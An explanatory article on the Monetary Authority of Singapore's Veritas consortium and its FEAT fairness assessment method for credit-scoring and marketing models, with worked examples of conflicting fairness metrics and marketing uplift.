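# The Veritas consortium of the Monetary Authority of Singapore and its method for assessing fairness in financial AI

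## How Veritas was founded and what it was asked to do

Veritas is a consortium of banks, insurers, technology firms and advisers that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, convened in November 2019. MAS had issued a short list of principles on the responsible use of artificial intelligence a year earlier, and it asked the consortium to turn them into something a bank could check its own systems against. The first phase covered only fairness in two banking uses of AI: credit scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, and customer marketing, which selects the customers who will hear about a product. That phase ended on 6 January 2021, when MAS announced a method for assessing fairness, case studies of both uses, and open-source code in *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of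 Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

MAS uses the term "AIDA" for artificial intelligence and data analytics. An AIDA system is any system that uses either to make or support a decision, so the term covers ordinary statistical scorecards as well as machine learning.

### The FEAT principles

In April 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, 2018) named ten people to write a guide to the responsible use of AI and data analytics in finance. David Hardoon, then the regulator's chief data officer, co-chaired the group with Hsieh Fu Hua, a former chairman of the banking group UOB. Six of the others ran data or analytics work at Allianz, Standard Chartered, the Singapore Exchange and the three local banks, DBS, UOB and OCBC. The other two were a senior lawyer and a company director. MAS listed nobody from a consumer organisation.

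The committee took comments from financial firms, industry associations, technology providers and academics. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2018) released the final principles on 12 November, known as FEAT for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb thought they were the first guidelines of their kind from any central bank or financial regulator (*Meet FEAT*, 2018).

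There are fourteen principles, and FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on financial inclusion, reprints them all on a single page. Two concern ethics; one of these asks firms to hold automated decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human ones. Five concern accountability: a firm answers for models it buys as well as for those it builds, for instance, and gives customers a way to appeal. Three concern transparency. The remaining four are the fairness principles, which the consortium later labelled F1 to F4. In plain words:

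- **F1.** AIDA-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage any person or group, unless the firm can justify those decisions.
- **F2.** A firm that uses personal attributes, such as sex, age or marital status, as inputs to a decision should be able to justify using them.
- **F3.** Firms should regularly check their data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to keep unintentional bias to a minimum.
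- **F4.** Firms should regularly review the decisions themselves, to see that the models behave as their designers intended.

F1 concerns a system's outcomes and F2 concerns its inputs, and a firm can satisfy one while failing the other. A credit model that does not use an applicant's sex may still turn down more women than men, because other inputs, such as income or length of employment, can differ between the sexes. Under F2, a bank may use a personal attribute if it has a good enough reason. In some cases the reason may be that leaving the attribute out would make the outcome worse for a disadvantaged group.

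A month after the principles were released, PwC pointed out in *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) that they neither define "justified" nor give criteria for it, and that each firm would have to settle the matter in its own internal rules. The phrase "systematically disadvantaged" is also unclear. It could mean that a group gets fewer loans than others, or that it gets fewer than its repayment record would warrant, and a bank could violate the principle under the first reading but not the second. Lachlan McCalman, who worked on the Veritas method at Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit research group, raises the same problem with the word "relevant" in F3 in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (2021). In his view, questions like these have no single uncontested answer, and any answer involves ethical judgement.

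There was also no way to verify that a firm was following the principles, so a bank that wanted to comply could not show that it had. Tan (2019) reported in The Edge Singapore article *MAS, financial institutions form Veritas to build trust in AI* that MAS and its partners had set no minimum standard for systems and no procedure for evaluating them. This was partly deliberate, because MAS offered the principles as guidance and expected firms to put more effort into decisions that mattered more.

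### What a fairness metric is

Researchers had meanwhile developed many fairness metrics, which address one part of this problem. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. To compute one, an analyst sorts people into groups, such as men and women, and compares the system's decisions or predictions for each group. The analyst might compare the share of applicants the bank approves, or how often predictions are wrong.

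Two fairness metrics can give different results for the same loan decisions. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and the bank approves 60 of the men and 50 of the women. The approval rates differ by ten percentage points. Now suppose that those 60 men and 50 women are the only applicants who would repay. The bank has approved every reliable borrower, and a metric that compares approval rates only among reliable borrowers shows no gap. Both results are correct, so someone has to judge which one is relevant to whether the lending is fair.

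A metric also can't show whether F1's exception for justified decisions applies, because it measures the size of a gap and not the reason for it.

By 2019, governments, companies and other bodies had published hundreds of sets of AI principles, and academics had published dozens of metrics. But McCalman found little guidance on how to translate the principles into metrics for a system that makes consequential decisions. MAS set up Veritas to provide that guidance for finance.

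### The launch in November 2019

Singapore's government presented Veritas as part of national policy. Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat launched the country's National AI Strategy at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 13 November 2019. The strategy included a new National AI Office and five national projects, and Heng said the government had already committed more than 500 million dollars to AI research and development. In the same speech, *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Singapore FinTech Festival* (Heng, 2019), he discussed the good governance of new technology and described Veritas as providing open-source tools that financial firms could use to keep their use of AI fair, ethical, accountable and transparent.

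The Monetary Authority of Singapore gave details the same day in *MAS partners financial industry to create framework for responsible use of AI* (2019). Veritas would provide "a verifiable way" to build the FEAT principles into AIDA systems. Its tools would work across business lines, from retail banking to corporate finance, and in different countries. The work would start with customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection.

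There were 17 members at the start. Fourteen were financial institutions:

- **Banks:** Bank of China, BNP Paribas, BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, MUFG, Standard Chartered, UnionBank of the Philippines and UOB.
- **Insurance groups:** AXA, Ping An, Prudential's Singapore company and Swiss Re.

The other three were MAS, the accounting and consulting firm EY, and SGInnovate, an organisation that supports technology start-ups in Singapore. EY was to help MAS create the framework, develop the metrics and write up the findings. SGInnovate was to bring in outside experts.

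HSBC, a large international bank, saw benefits in Veritas beyond Singapore. HSBC (2019) described the planned framework as "standardised and modular". Andy Maguire, the bank's chief operating officer, expected it to try things out in Singapore and apply the results in other markets. Rakshit Kapoor, its group chief data officer, thought that working alongside one regulator would help HSBC deal with regulators elsewhere.

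Hardoon, by then MAS's special adviser on AI, told Tan at the festival that no case of AI discrimination had prompted the project. He called it "precautionary" and said MAS wanted to settle where the boundaries lay before something went wrong. The members would study real uses, such as lending to small businesses or setting insurance premiums, to draw up what he called "a checklist" of the components a firm would need to meet the FEAT principles. The components would be the same for everyone, but the minimum threshold a system had to reach could vary. The members would also decide together whether to build monitoring into an algorithm or run it from outside.

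"MAS doesn't want to dictate," Hardoon told Tan. It would supply a framework, and the members would agree on the standards together. That is an unusual position for a body that licenses and supervises most of the firms involved, and it shaped what followed, since a consortium that works by agreement among banks is unlikely to produce a rule that many of them would fail. Hardoon still hoped that, if the project worked, other industries and perhaps other countries would copy it.

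Two local banks, DBS and UOB, took part in both the FEAT principles and Veritas. OCBC helped to write the principles but was not among the first 17 members of Veritas. Tan wrote that UOB was the only local bank involved in both and that DBS had no hand in the principles, but the committee list that MAS published in April 2018 includes Paul Cobban, DBS's chief data and transformation officer. Hardoon gave Tan no direct reason for OCBC's absence. He noted that the bank had worked on FEAT and said he hoped to invite more participants later.

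### The technology firms arrive

No technology company was among the founders. The first to take part, initially as a guest, was Element AI, a Canadian developer of AI software. One of its co-founders, Nicolas Chapados, was one of two speakers at an expert session that SGInnovate held for members two days after the launch. Element AI became a member some months later.

On 28 May 2020 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reported in *"Fairness Metrics" To Aid Responsible AI Adoption In Financial Services* (2020) that eight new members had brought the consortium to 25. The Business Times' *MAS to create 'fairness metrics' for AI, analytics adoption in financial services* lists MAS, SGInnovate and EY, which were already members, and 16 financial institutions, up from 14. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Element AI, two professional bodies (CFA Society Singapore and the Bankers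 Association for Finance and Trade), and Gradient Institute together with IAG Firemark Labs, the innovation arm of an Australian insurer. The total is 25 if Gradient Institute and Firemark Labs count as one member. The technology firms and the AI researchers therefore all joined between November 2019 and May 2020.

The firms' own statements are consistent with this. Microsoft called itself the latest of the 25 organisations when it announced its membership on 28 May. It joined as an advisory member and had already tried out the FEAT principles with Standard Chartered, Deutsche Bank, Visa and the law firm Linklaters, according to Retail Banker International's *Microsoft joins Veritas consortium for implementing AI in finance industry*. Element AI (2020) announced a "new collaborative relationship" on the same date. Google does not appear in the May 2020 breakdown, but Central Banking's *MAS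 completes first phase of AI ethics initiative* names it beside Amazon as a member in January 2021. Google probably joined with the second-phase group, for which MAS published a separate membership list.

### Phase one

By May 2020 the plan had narrowed. Fraud detection had dropped out of the first round, and of the four FEAT headings only fairness was left in it. MAS gave the two remaining uses to two teams:

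| Use | Team |
|---|---|
| Credit risk scoring | UOB and Element AI |
| Customer marketing | HSBC, IAG Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute |

MAS chose credit scoring because it affects most customers of financial institutions. It also chose marketing, arguing that AI should recommend "the right product to the right customer at the right time". This goal describes good marketing but gives little indication of what would make marketing unfair, so the marketing team had to work that out for itself. UOB and Element AI took on credit scoring, a more familiar problem, and narrowed it to unsecured lending, meaning loans without collateral. EY was in neither pairing, but McCalman counts it among the core members who spent 2020 on the method.

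In May 2020, MAS expected the teams to produce metrics. Sopnendu Mohanty, its chief fintech officer, called Veritas the first industry-wide collaboration to offer "a mathematical way to validate" AIDA systems against the FEAT principles. In Element AI's announcement, Johnson Poh, who led AI and data science at UOB, hoped for a set of metrics that could serve as an industry benchmark in credit scoring. The main product of January 2021 was instead a five-part procedure for assessing a system, in which the people responsible for that system choose the metrics and defend their choice. The software computes numbers, but it does not give banks a single approved number for a fair credit model.

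The consortium published its first report on 6 January 2021, six days after the last deadline MAS had given. MAS's launch release had promised the report for the second half of 2020, and in May 2020 the regulator moved the date to the end of the year. Tan, writing five days after the launch release, reported an earlier date of mid-2020.

Two documents came out that day, *FEAT Fairness Principles Assessment Methodology* and *FEAT Fairness Principles Assessment Case Studies* (Jamieson and Lai, 2021, *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*). Python code was released with them, one package for each use, according to *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, Li's (2021) presentation for MAS's AI Development Office. MAS had also planned to offer the code as a service on APIX, an online platform where financial firms and technology companies try out each other's software, so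 that a bank could have an outside provider run the checks.

The method creates no regulatory obligations, as Jamieson and Lai stressed, writing as lawyers for firms that might have to comply. They also wondered how the fairness principles would fare outside simulated studies. McCalman expected some or all of the member institutions to adopt the method internally and hoped they would publish at least part of their assessments. MAS had already set the agenda for a second phase, which would develop methods for ethics, accountability and transparency, as well as a fairness assessment for life and health insurance underwriting. The second phase would also take up the fraud detection work that the first had left out, now applied to insurance claims.

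## How the fairness assessment works

The method the consortium published in January 2021 consists of 18 questions in five parts, with long guidance on how to answer them. The people who design, build and run an AIDA system answer the questions and supply evidence. An independent assessor then judges how closely the system follows the four FEAT fairness principles. According to Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness* (2022), the work began when MAS asked what a bank should do in practice if society demands fair AI from it.

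The questions had to suit systems with very different purposes across a whole industry, but also be specific enough for staff who are not experts in fairness or ethics. McCalman describes these two requirements as conflicting. For example, asking how many rejected applicants would have repaid makes sense for a loan system but not for one that looks for fraudulent insurance claims. The consortium therefore asked every system owner the same general questions and let the owner choose a suitable fairness metric.

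### Roles and sequence

Li names three roles in an assessment. The developer builds the AIDA system, the deployer uses it, and the assessor judges it. In a bank that builds its own credit model, the developer and the deployer may be neighbouring teams. A bank that buys its model will need the vendor's help, because many of the questions concern data and design choices that only the vendor knows.

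Li sets out the work in six steps:

| Step | Material |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the scope of the assessment | Part A questions |
| 2. Adapt the assessment to the system | Part B to E questions |
| 3. Gather information | Everything the team needs for its answers |
| 4. Decide on measures and metrics | The choices, with reasons for them |
| 5. Complete the analysis and review | A self-assessment report, with feedback from internal stakeholders |
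| 6. Address the feedback and report the results | External reporting |

Owners have to choose a metric and defend it before they see its result. This makes it harder to pick whichever metric makes the system look best, although the owner of a system already in use may have a good idea of the results. McCalman would prefer owners to decide on their fairness objectives while they are still designing the system, and banks can use the same 18 questions as a design guide.

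"Independent" here means independent of the system's team. The assessor may still work for the bank, and the report at step 5 is a self-assessment that colleagues comment on first. It is uncertain how much of the report outsiders see. A full report would disclose a system's objectives, performance and customer profiles, and McCalman calls this kind of information highly sensitive for a bank.

### Part A: objectives and context

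A hypothetical bank uses a statistical model to decide on applications for unsecured personal loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts, age and time in their current job to estimate how likely they are to repay. The bank approves everyone whose estimate is above a cut-off.

In Part A the owner describes what the system is for, whom it affects, how it could harm or benefit them, and what fair treatment would mean. These answers mainly help apply F1, the principle against systematically disadvantaging people without justification. Nobody can check a system against F1 until someone has specified which people and which disadvantage to consider. Jamieson and Lai add that the later parts use the objectives as the benchmark for judging the system's fairness and any trade-off between fairness and business goals.

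The owner works from harms and benefits towards a metric, in the order McCalman proposes. The owner first works out whom the system affects and in what circumstances, then lists the harms and benefits for those people, and then estimates how these are spread across the population. The metric is whatever measures that spread. It may already have a name among researchers, or it may be new and specific to the system. A team that started with the metrics would face dozens of formulas and have little reason to prefer any of them.

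For the loan system, the obvious benefit is getting a loan. One harm is rejecting somebody who would have repaid, and another is approving somebody who can't repay and ends up in debt. The owner suspects that the first harm falls more heavily on women, because women who have come back to work after a career break have spent little time in their current job. The owner therefore writes down the fairness objective that women who would repay should be as likely to get a loan as men who would repay. To measure this, the bank needs a metric calculated only on applicants who would repay. If the owner had been more worried about unaffordable debt, the bank would have needed a metric based on defaults among the people it approved.

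McCalman acknowledges that this approach leaves some problems unsolved. Most standard metrics treat all harms as equal in size, but a cancelled credit card can do far more harm to someone short of money than to a rich customer. Some harms, such as mental anguish, cannot be measured at all. There is also no accepted way to weigh different kinds of harm and benefit against each other. If the imagined bank lowers its cut-off for everyone, it will wrongly reject fewer women but leave more women with debts they cannot pay. The owner has to decide how much of one harm to accept in order to reduce the other, and the guidance can only help the owner recognise that choice.

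### Part B: unintended bias in data and models

In Part B, the owner reports errors and biases in the system's data and models and explains what the team has done about them. This part addresses F3, the principle on checking data and models.

Jamieson and Lai illustrate the danger with an example from the legal scholar Tom C.W. Lin. Suppose someone trains an AI system on records of white-collar workers from the 1940s to the 1970s and uses it to predict who will succeed in such jobs. It would probably favour white men of a certain age. Even accurate records could produce that result, because they reflect who was able to get those jobs at the time.

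The imagined bank has a similar problem, because it knows whether people repaid only if it gave them a loan. If its staff used to turn down most applicants who were new to their jobs, the bank has few repayment records for women returning from a career break, so the model's estimates for them are unreliable. The owner also discovers a simpler fault in the database, which resets an employee's time in work to zero after a long leave.

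The second fault is easy to fix, for example by recording total years of work. The missing repayment records are harder to fix, because cleaning the data won't reveal whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank could buy data on how they repaid other lenders, or approve a small sample of borderline applicants and track their repayments, at some cost. A good Part B answer would describe both problems and identify which of them remains.

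### Part C: measuring disadvantage

In Part C, the owner applies the metrics to the groups from Part A, and the result is the main evidence on F1. For the loan system, the owner estimates how often the model rejects applicants who would have repaid, separately for men and women. Because of the missing records in Part B, these rates can only be estimated, and the assessor needs to know how uncertain the estimates are.

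If the estimate shows that the bank wrongly rejects women more often than men, the owner needs to compare the system with alternatives to judge whether the gap is justified. The team could retrain the model with the corrected work histories, or try another cut-off, and see how each change would affect the gap and the bank's losses from unpaid loans. The current version is hard to defend if a small rise in losses would close most of the gap, but easier to defend if every alternative would leave many more borrowers in default.

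The method has no passing score because the owner chooses the metric. Two careful assessors could look at the same gap and alternatives and disagree about whether the owner has justified the gap. The written answers at least give both assessors the same facts and reasons to evaluate.

### Part D: personal attributes

In Part D the owner identifies the personal attributes that the system uses and justifies each one, as F2 requires. The imagined loan model uses age. To justify this, the owner could train the model with and without age and compare its accuracy and the gaps between groups. Better accuracy would be a weak justification if the improvement were tiny and older applicants lost many loans because the model used age.

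This comparison depends on the objectives in Part A and the measurements in Part C, so it makes sense for Part D to come late. The comparison may also require the owner to justify leaving an attribute out, or at least to consider what would happen if the bank included it. For example, a loan model given an applicant's sex might learn that a short time in the job is a poor indicator of risk for women returning to work.

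Jamieson and Lai report a result of this kind from HSBC's simulated marketing study, in which the system would have rejected more foreign nationals if it had ignored nationality. They conclude that using nationality satisfied F1 as well as F2. A bank that removes every personal attribute from its models has therefore not finished Part D, and may have made its results in Part C worse. The bank will also need to hold some attributes that it never gives to the model, because it cannot compare women's outcomes with men's without knowing which applicants are women.

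### Part E: monitoring

In the last part, the owner describes how the bank monitors and reviews the system once it is running. This addresses F4, on the regular review of decisions, and the word "regularly" in F3. A model could pass Parts B and C in January and become unfair by December because the applicants or the economy have changed.

HSBC's simulated study included a three-stage monitoring plan. Staff would analyse the system before a marketing campaign to catch any large shift and watch its output during the campaign, and senior managers would review the outcome afterwards. Jamieson and Lai suggest that a bank could build on its managers' existing responsibilities. In Singapore, it could add the daily operation of AIDA systems to the duties of senior managers under MAS's guidelines on individual accountability and conduct, which were due to take effect in September 2021.

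A loan system is harder to monitor than a short campaign. The imagined bank can compare approval rates for men and women every month, but it must wait a year or more to learn who has repaid, and it will never learn directly which rejected applicants would have repaid. The owner therefore chooses early warning signs, such as a sudden drop in approvals for women who are new to their jobs. The plan also specifies who has to act on a warning and when the bank would stop using the model.

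The assessor now has the answers to all five parts. In McCalman's account, the assessor judges how closely the system aligns with the principles, so the outcome need not be a simple pass or fail. The imagined system might do well on Parts A and D but poorly on Part B, because the missing repayment records weaken everything that depends on them.

### Hundreds of models

Assessing the single model in the loan example took a good deal of work. A large bank may have hundreds of models, many of them small, experimental or for research only. McCalman concedes that fully assessing each one could be "an impossible workload".

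The method recommends that banks scale the assessment to the risk by sorting systems into risk categories, each with its own version of the assessment. The category could depend on how complex a system is, how much it does without human involvement, how much damage its mistakes cause and how many people it affects. Banks would answer all 18 questions in full for the riskiest systems. For others, they would give less detailed answers or answer only some of the questions, and they could exempt a model that only informs future research.

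A hypothetical bank with 300 models would have to produce 5,400 answers if it answered all 18 questions for each model. If it exempted 200 models, put six questions to the owners of another 80 and assessed the last 20 in full, the total would fall to 840. Any bank with a few important models and many minor ones would see a similar drop.

Almost all of the saving comes from models that get little or no scrutiny, so it is important that the bank sorts its models correctly. Banks already sort models by risk as part of model risk management, the routine checks they run to catch faulty models. The consortium designed the assessment to fit into those checks, but McCalman points out that they focus on financial harms. A model that decides which struggling customers get a payment holiday may involve little money for the bank but matter a great deal to the customers. A bank that reused its old risk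 categories could exempt that model without considering whom it might harm.

Li's sequence offers a partial remedy because Part A comes before the team adapts the rest of the assessment. A bank could require a short version of Part A for every model that affects customers and use the answers to sort the models. This would add far less work than full assessments.

In 2020, the core team tried the method on real and synthetic systems, and its member banks carried out internal assessments of systems similar to those in the published case studies. These trials make it likely that a bank can complete an assessment with help from some of the people who developed the method. They don't show whether an ordinary model team could do so without that help when it has many other systems to assess.

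### The 2022 revision and the 2023 pilots

The insurer Swiss Re and the consulting firm Accenture revised the fairness method in the second phase and applied it to insurance underwriting, where an insurer decides whom to cover and at what price. MAS announced the results in February 2022 in a release carried by Mondo Visione (2022). Underwriting is a hard case for Part D because insurers commonly use personal attributes such as age to price life cover.

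By the second phase, the fairness method was one part of a larger set. Swiss Re describes that phase's publications as an assessment method and use cases for all four FEAT headings. MAS also released a FEAT checklist and planned pilots in financial institutions. The checklist is close to what Hardoon said in 2019 the members would draw up.

Those pilots are the best evidence so far on whether firms can use the method in their ordinary work. On 26 June 2023 the consortium, which had grown to 31 members, published a white paper on seven institutions that had tried to build the Veritas method into their internal governance. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes Toolkit for Responsible Use of AI in Financial Sector* gives the main lessons. A firm needs a consistent framework for responsible AI across the countries where it operates. It should match the amount of governance to the risk of each use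 of AI. It also needs responsible AI practices and training for its new AI staff.

The second lesson supports the risk-scaling reply because it comes from firms that had tried to fit the method into their own procedures. However, all three lessons concern how a firm organises itself. Rajah & Tann Asia's summary contains no figures for the hours an assessment took or the number of models each institution assessed. It also does not report that any institution found an unfair system, or changed one so that customers were treated better. The pilots tested whether the method could fit into a firm's governance, not whether it made decisions fairer.

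The consortium released further improvements to the fairness method on the same occasion, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*. It planned to train people and get more institutions to adopt the method after June 2023, so adoption was evidently still incomplete two and a half years after the first publication.

### Legal standing

The assessment was voluntary when the consortium published it. Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance*, a tutorial for a research conference in March 2021, calls it one of the first practical methods of its kind that a major regulator had implemented "(as guidance)". McCalman hoped that assessments would become common practice anyway and that regulators elsewhere would draw on them for future rules.

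MAS has since issued broader and firmer guidance on AI. Its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, of 7 October 2026, set out its supervisory expectations for all financial institutions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. Benicia Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert says the first deadline covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the life cycle of an AI system and the firm's own capability.

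Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations. Firms should have clear accountability for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and match their efforts to the level of risk. The list does not mention fairness, the FEAT principles, or Veritas. The Veritas method also scales effort to risk, but so does most risk management, so this similarity isn't evidence that MAS took the idea from Veritas.

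The draft guidelines that MAS released for consultation on 13 November 2025 cover fairness. MAS intended them to complement the FEAT principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a briefing on the consultation. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists fairness among the draft's life cycle controls, alongside controls such as data management, human oversight and testing.

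MAS may have changed the draft before adopting it. If it kept fairness among the life cycle controls, banks have until 7 October 2028 to meet its expectations for fairness. A connection to the FEAT principles would not make the Veritas assessment compulsory, because a bank can follow the principles in other ways. Tan reports that MAS wants each institution to decide how best to meet the guidelines, given the nature and scale of its use of AI.

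## Measuring fairness in credit scoring and customer marketing

In the credit study, UOB and Element AI set out to measure the data and models behind credit scores against the fairness principles, according to Treasury Today. The marketing team studied a personal loan, and HSBC (2021) reports that it led this work.

Credit scoring and customer marketing need different fairness metrics. A lender decides who gets a loan, so an analyst can compare its decisions with applicants' ability to repay. A marketing system only changes the chance that somebody takes a loan, so the analyst must first work out which loans the campaign caused.

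### Public studies and private tests

McCalman reports that the team published studies of synthetic data, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones, and open data, which anyone may use. McCalman describes the personal-loan study as synthetic, so the credit study presumably used the open data.

This choice was made to protect confidentiality, since competitors could use the details of a real system and privacy law may cover some of them. The banks assessed similar systems internally to help keep the public studies informative about real ones. Gradient Institute reports that the developers applied the method to live systems at two large banks. These were probably HSBC and UOB, the only banks in the core team.

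Outsiders can examine the reasoning and code in the public studies, but they can't learn from them whether either bank's live system was fair, or whether the bank changed anything after testing it. Synthetic data are also limited because whoever generates them decides how income, nationality and default are related. A study of such data can show that a metric detects a problem the designers put there, but not how common the problem is among real customers.

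Open data can contain real patterns and is useful for comparing methods, even though the patterns usually come from another lender's customers. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), for example, uses seven real data sets to test techniques for making credit models fairer and measures how those techniques affect the lender's profit.

McCalman worked on the marketing study and gives no figures from the credit study. But any team assessing a credit model has to choose among several reasonable fairness metrics, and simple arithmetic shows why the choice is hard.

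### Three metrics for a loan decision

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups, X and Y. In the formulas below, P stands for a share of the people described after the vertical bar.

Demographic parity means that the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(approved | X) = P(approved | Y)

Equal opportunity concerns only the applicants who would repay. The lender must approve the same share of them in each group:

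P(approved | would repay, X) = P(approved | would repay, Y)

Predictive parity concerns only the applicants whom the lender approves. The same share of them must repay in each group:

P(repays | approved, X) = P(repays | approved, Y)

*Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from France's financial supervisor, sorts the metrics for comparing groups into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. Demographic parity is the main metric for independence. Equal opportunity relaxes separation by dropping the requirement that the lender approve the same share of would-be defaulters in each group. Predictive parity, as defined here, relaxes sufficiency by dropping the requirement that rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate in each group.

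The three metrics need different data. A bank can check demographic parity as soon as it has made its decisions, and predictive parity once it knows which borrowers repaid their loans. Equal opportunity is the hardest to check because it depends on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which the bank has no record of. Chhun and colleagues note that lenders can estimate these outcomes with techniques known as reject inference, which have had mixed success.

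### How the metrics conflict

In this illustrative example, groups X and Y each have 100 applicants. In group X, 80 would repay, and the lender approves 72 of them along with 8 who would default. In group Y, only 50 would repay. The table shows two policies the lender might follow for group Y.

| | Group X | Group Y, lenient policy | Group Y, strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 72 of 80 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
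| Approved, would default | 8 of 20 | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Default rate among the approved | 10% | 31% | 10% |

Both policies achieve equal opportunity, since a reliable applicant has a 90% chance of approval in either group. Under the lenient policy, the lender also approves 40% of would-be defaulters in each group, which fully satisfies separation. But approved borrowers in Y default about three times as often as those in X. An owner worried about unaffordable debt would object to that, as would the bank's shareholders.

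The strict policy brings the default rate in Y down to 10% and so achieves predictive parity as well. But it also lowers the approval rate in Y to 50%, 30 percentage points below the rate in X, and creates a gap in approval rates among would-be defaulters, with 40% approved in X and only 10% in Y.

The strict policy also requires a better model. Compared with the lenient policy, the lender rejects 15 more defaulters in Y without losing any reliable borrowers. If it raised the cut-off on the same model, it would normally lose some reliable borrowers too, and equal opportunity would no longer hold.

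Neither policy achieves demographic parity. To match X's approval rate, the lender would have to approve 80 people in Y, where only 50 would repay, so at least 30 would default even if the lender knew who would repay.

The lender could approve fewer people in X instead. Chhun and colleagues illustrate this with the same repayment rates and a lender that approves 60 people from each group. All 60 approved applicants in the stronger group repay, but the lender turns away 20 others who would also have repaid. In the weaker group, it approves all 50 reliable applicants and 10 who default.

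### The general result

No lender can satisfy all three metrics when the groups would repay at different rates. The reason is that there are two ways to calculate the share of a group that gets a loan and repays it:

approval rate × repayment rate among the approved = share who would repay × approval rate among those who would repay

For group X, both sides equal 80% × 90%, or 72%. Demographic parity, predictive parity and equal opportunity each require a different one of these four quantities to be the same in both groups. If all three hold, the fourth quantity, the share who would repay, must also be the same, unless the lender makes no loans that are repaid.

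A lender can still satisfy two of the three. If it approved 45 reliable applicants and 5 others in each of X and Y, approval rates and default rates would match. But it would approve only 56% of the reliable applicants in X, compared with 90% in Y.

The best-known proofs concern error rates, not demographic parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers yes-or-no predictions. Applied to lending, its result is that if groups would repay at different rates and the lender achieves predictive parity, it can't both reject the same share of people who would repay in each group and approve the same share of people who would default. The main exception is a lender that never approves anyone who would default. Under the strict policy, for example, the lender wrongly rejects 10% of reliable applicants in both groups, but its rate of wrongly approving defaulters is four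 times as high in X.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment in every group, and likewise for every other score. The groups will then differ in the average score of people who would repay, the average score of people who would default, or both, unless the groups have equal repayment rates or the score predicts perfectly.

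Real lenders rarely meet either exception, although better prediction reduces the conflict. Chhun and colleagues also consider a lender that approves 90% of reliable applicants and 10% of would-be defaulters in each group. About 3% of approved borrowers would then default in the stronger group and 10% in the weaker one. That gap is 7 percentage points, compared with 21 under the lenient policy above, which approved 40% of would-be defaulters. Chhun and colleagues conclude that choosing a metric means balancing fairness, performance and inclusion, and that an institution should state that balance explicitly.

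### Uncertainty in the numbers

The example assumes that the lender knows how rejected applicants would have behaved. Under the lenient policy it rejects 35 people in group Y, of whom 5 would have repaid. If the true number were 15, the lender would have approved 45 of the group's 60 repayers, or 75%, and the apparent equality with group X would be due to an error of ten people in the lender's estimate.

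Chance could also produce a gap of about ten percentage points in equal opportunity if there were only 80 reliable applicants in one group and 50 in the other, even if the lender treated both groups alike. Chhun and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, with each metric.

Comparing men with women can hide a disadvantage for women under 25. To check for this, a bank has to divide its applicants into smaller groups, which makes each estimate less certain. A bank with few young female applicants may therefore be unable to tell whether it treats them fairly, whichever fairness metric it uses.

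### What a marketing system is responsible for

Being selected for a phone call matters less than the loan that may follow. The marketing team therefore adopted a principle of responsibility instead of comparing how often the system selected people from different groups. Under this principle, which McCalman sets out, a marketing system bears some responsibility for a product's harms and benefits if the marketing causes someone to acquire a product they would not otherwise have obtained. For example, he says that an assessor examining a system that encourages people to take up smoking should consider the effects of smoking.

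A bank might object that it checks every application and that customers choose whether to borrow. The principle allows for this objection because it holds the marketing system only partly responsible. It doesn't specify how much responsibility the system bears, and a bank that accepts the principle could still disagree with an assessor about how many extra defaults would be too many.

Under the principle, the owner of a marketing system can't treat defaults as the credit department's concern alone if the campaign brought in borrowers who would otherwise have stayed out of debt.

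### Uplift

To apply the principle, an analyst has to separate the loans that marketing caused from those that customers would have taken anyway. The difference is known as uplift:

uplift = P(takes loan | contacted) − P(takes loan | not contacted)

The share of contacted customers who take a loan is a poor measure of the effect of contacting them. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling* (2024) explains that some people would take a loan without any contact, and that contact puts others off.

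Suppose that 6% of contacted customers in group V take a loan, compared with 4% of similar customers whom the bank left alone. In group W the figures are 5% and 4.5%. The uplift is 2 percentage points in V and half a point in W, even though the response rates of contacted customers are similar. For every 10,000 customers contacted in each group, the campaign therefore causes 200 extra loans in V and 50 in W. W is missing out if the loans mostly help people, but V bears more of the harm if they mostly lead to trouble.

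A bank can't observe uplift for a single customer, because it either contacts that person or doesn't. It has to compare groups, and the safest way is to choose at random whom to leave out of the campaign. Otherwise the bank will tend to contact the people it expects to respond, and those it leaves out will differ from them in other ways.

By a common rule of thumb for sample sizes, such an experiment would need about 2,000 contacted and 2,000 uncontacted customers to detect the uplift in V reliably. For the much smaller effect in W, it would need about 29,000 of each. The bank may not have that many customers from a small minority group.

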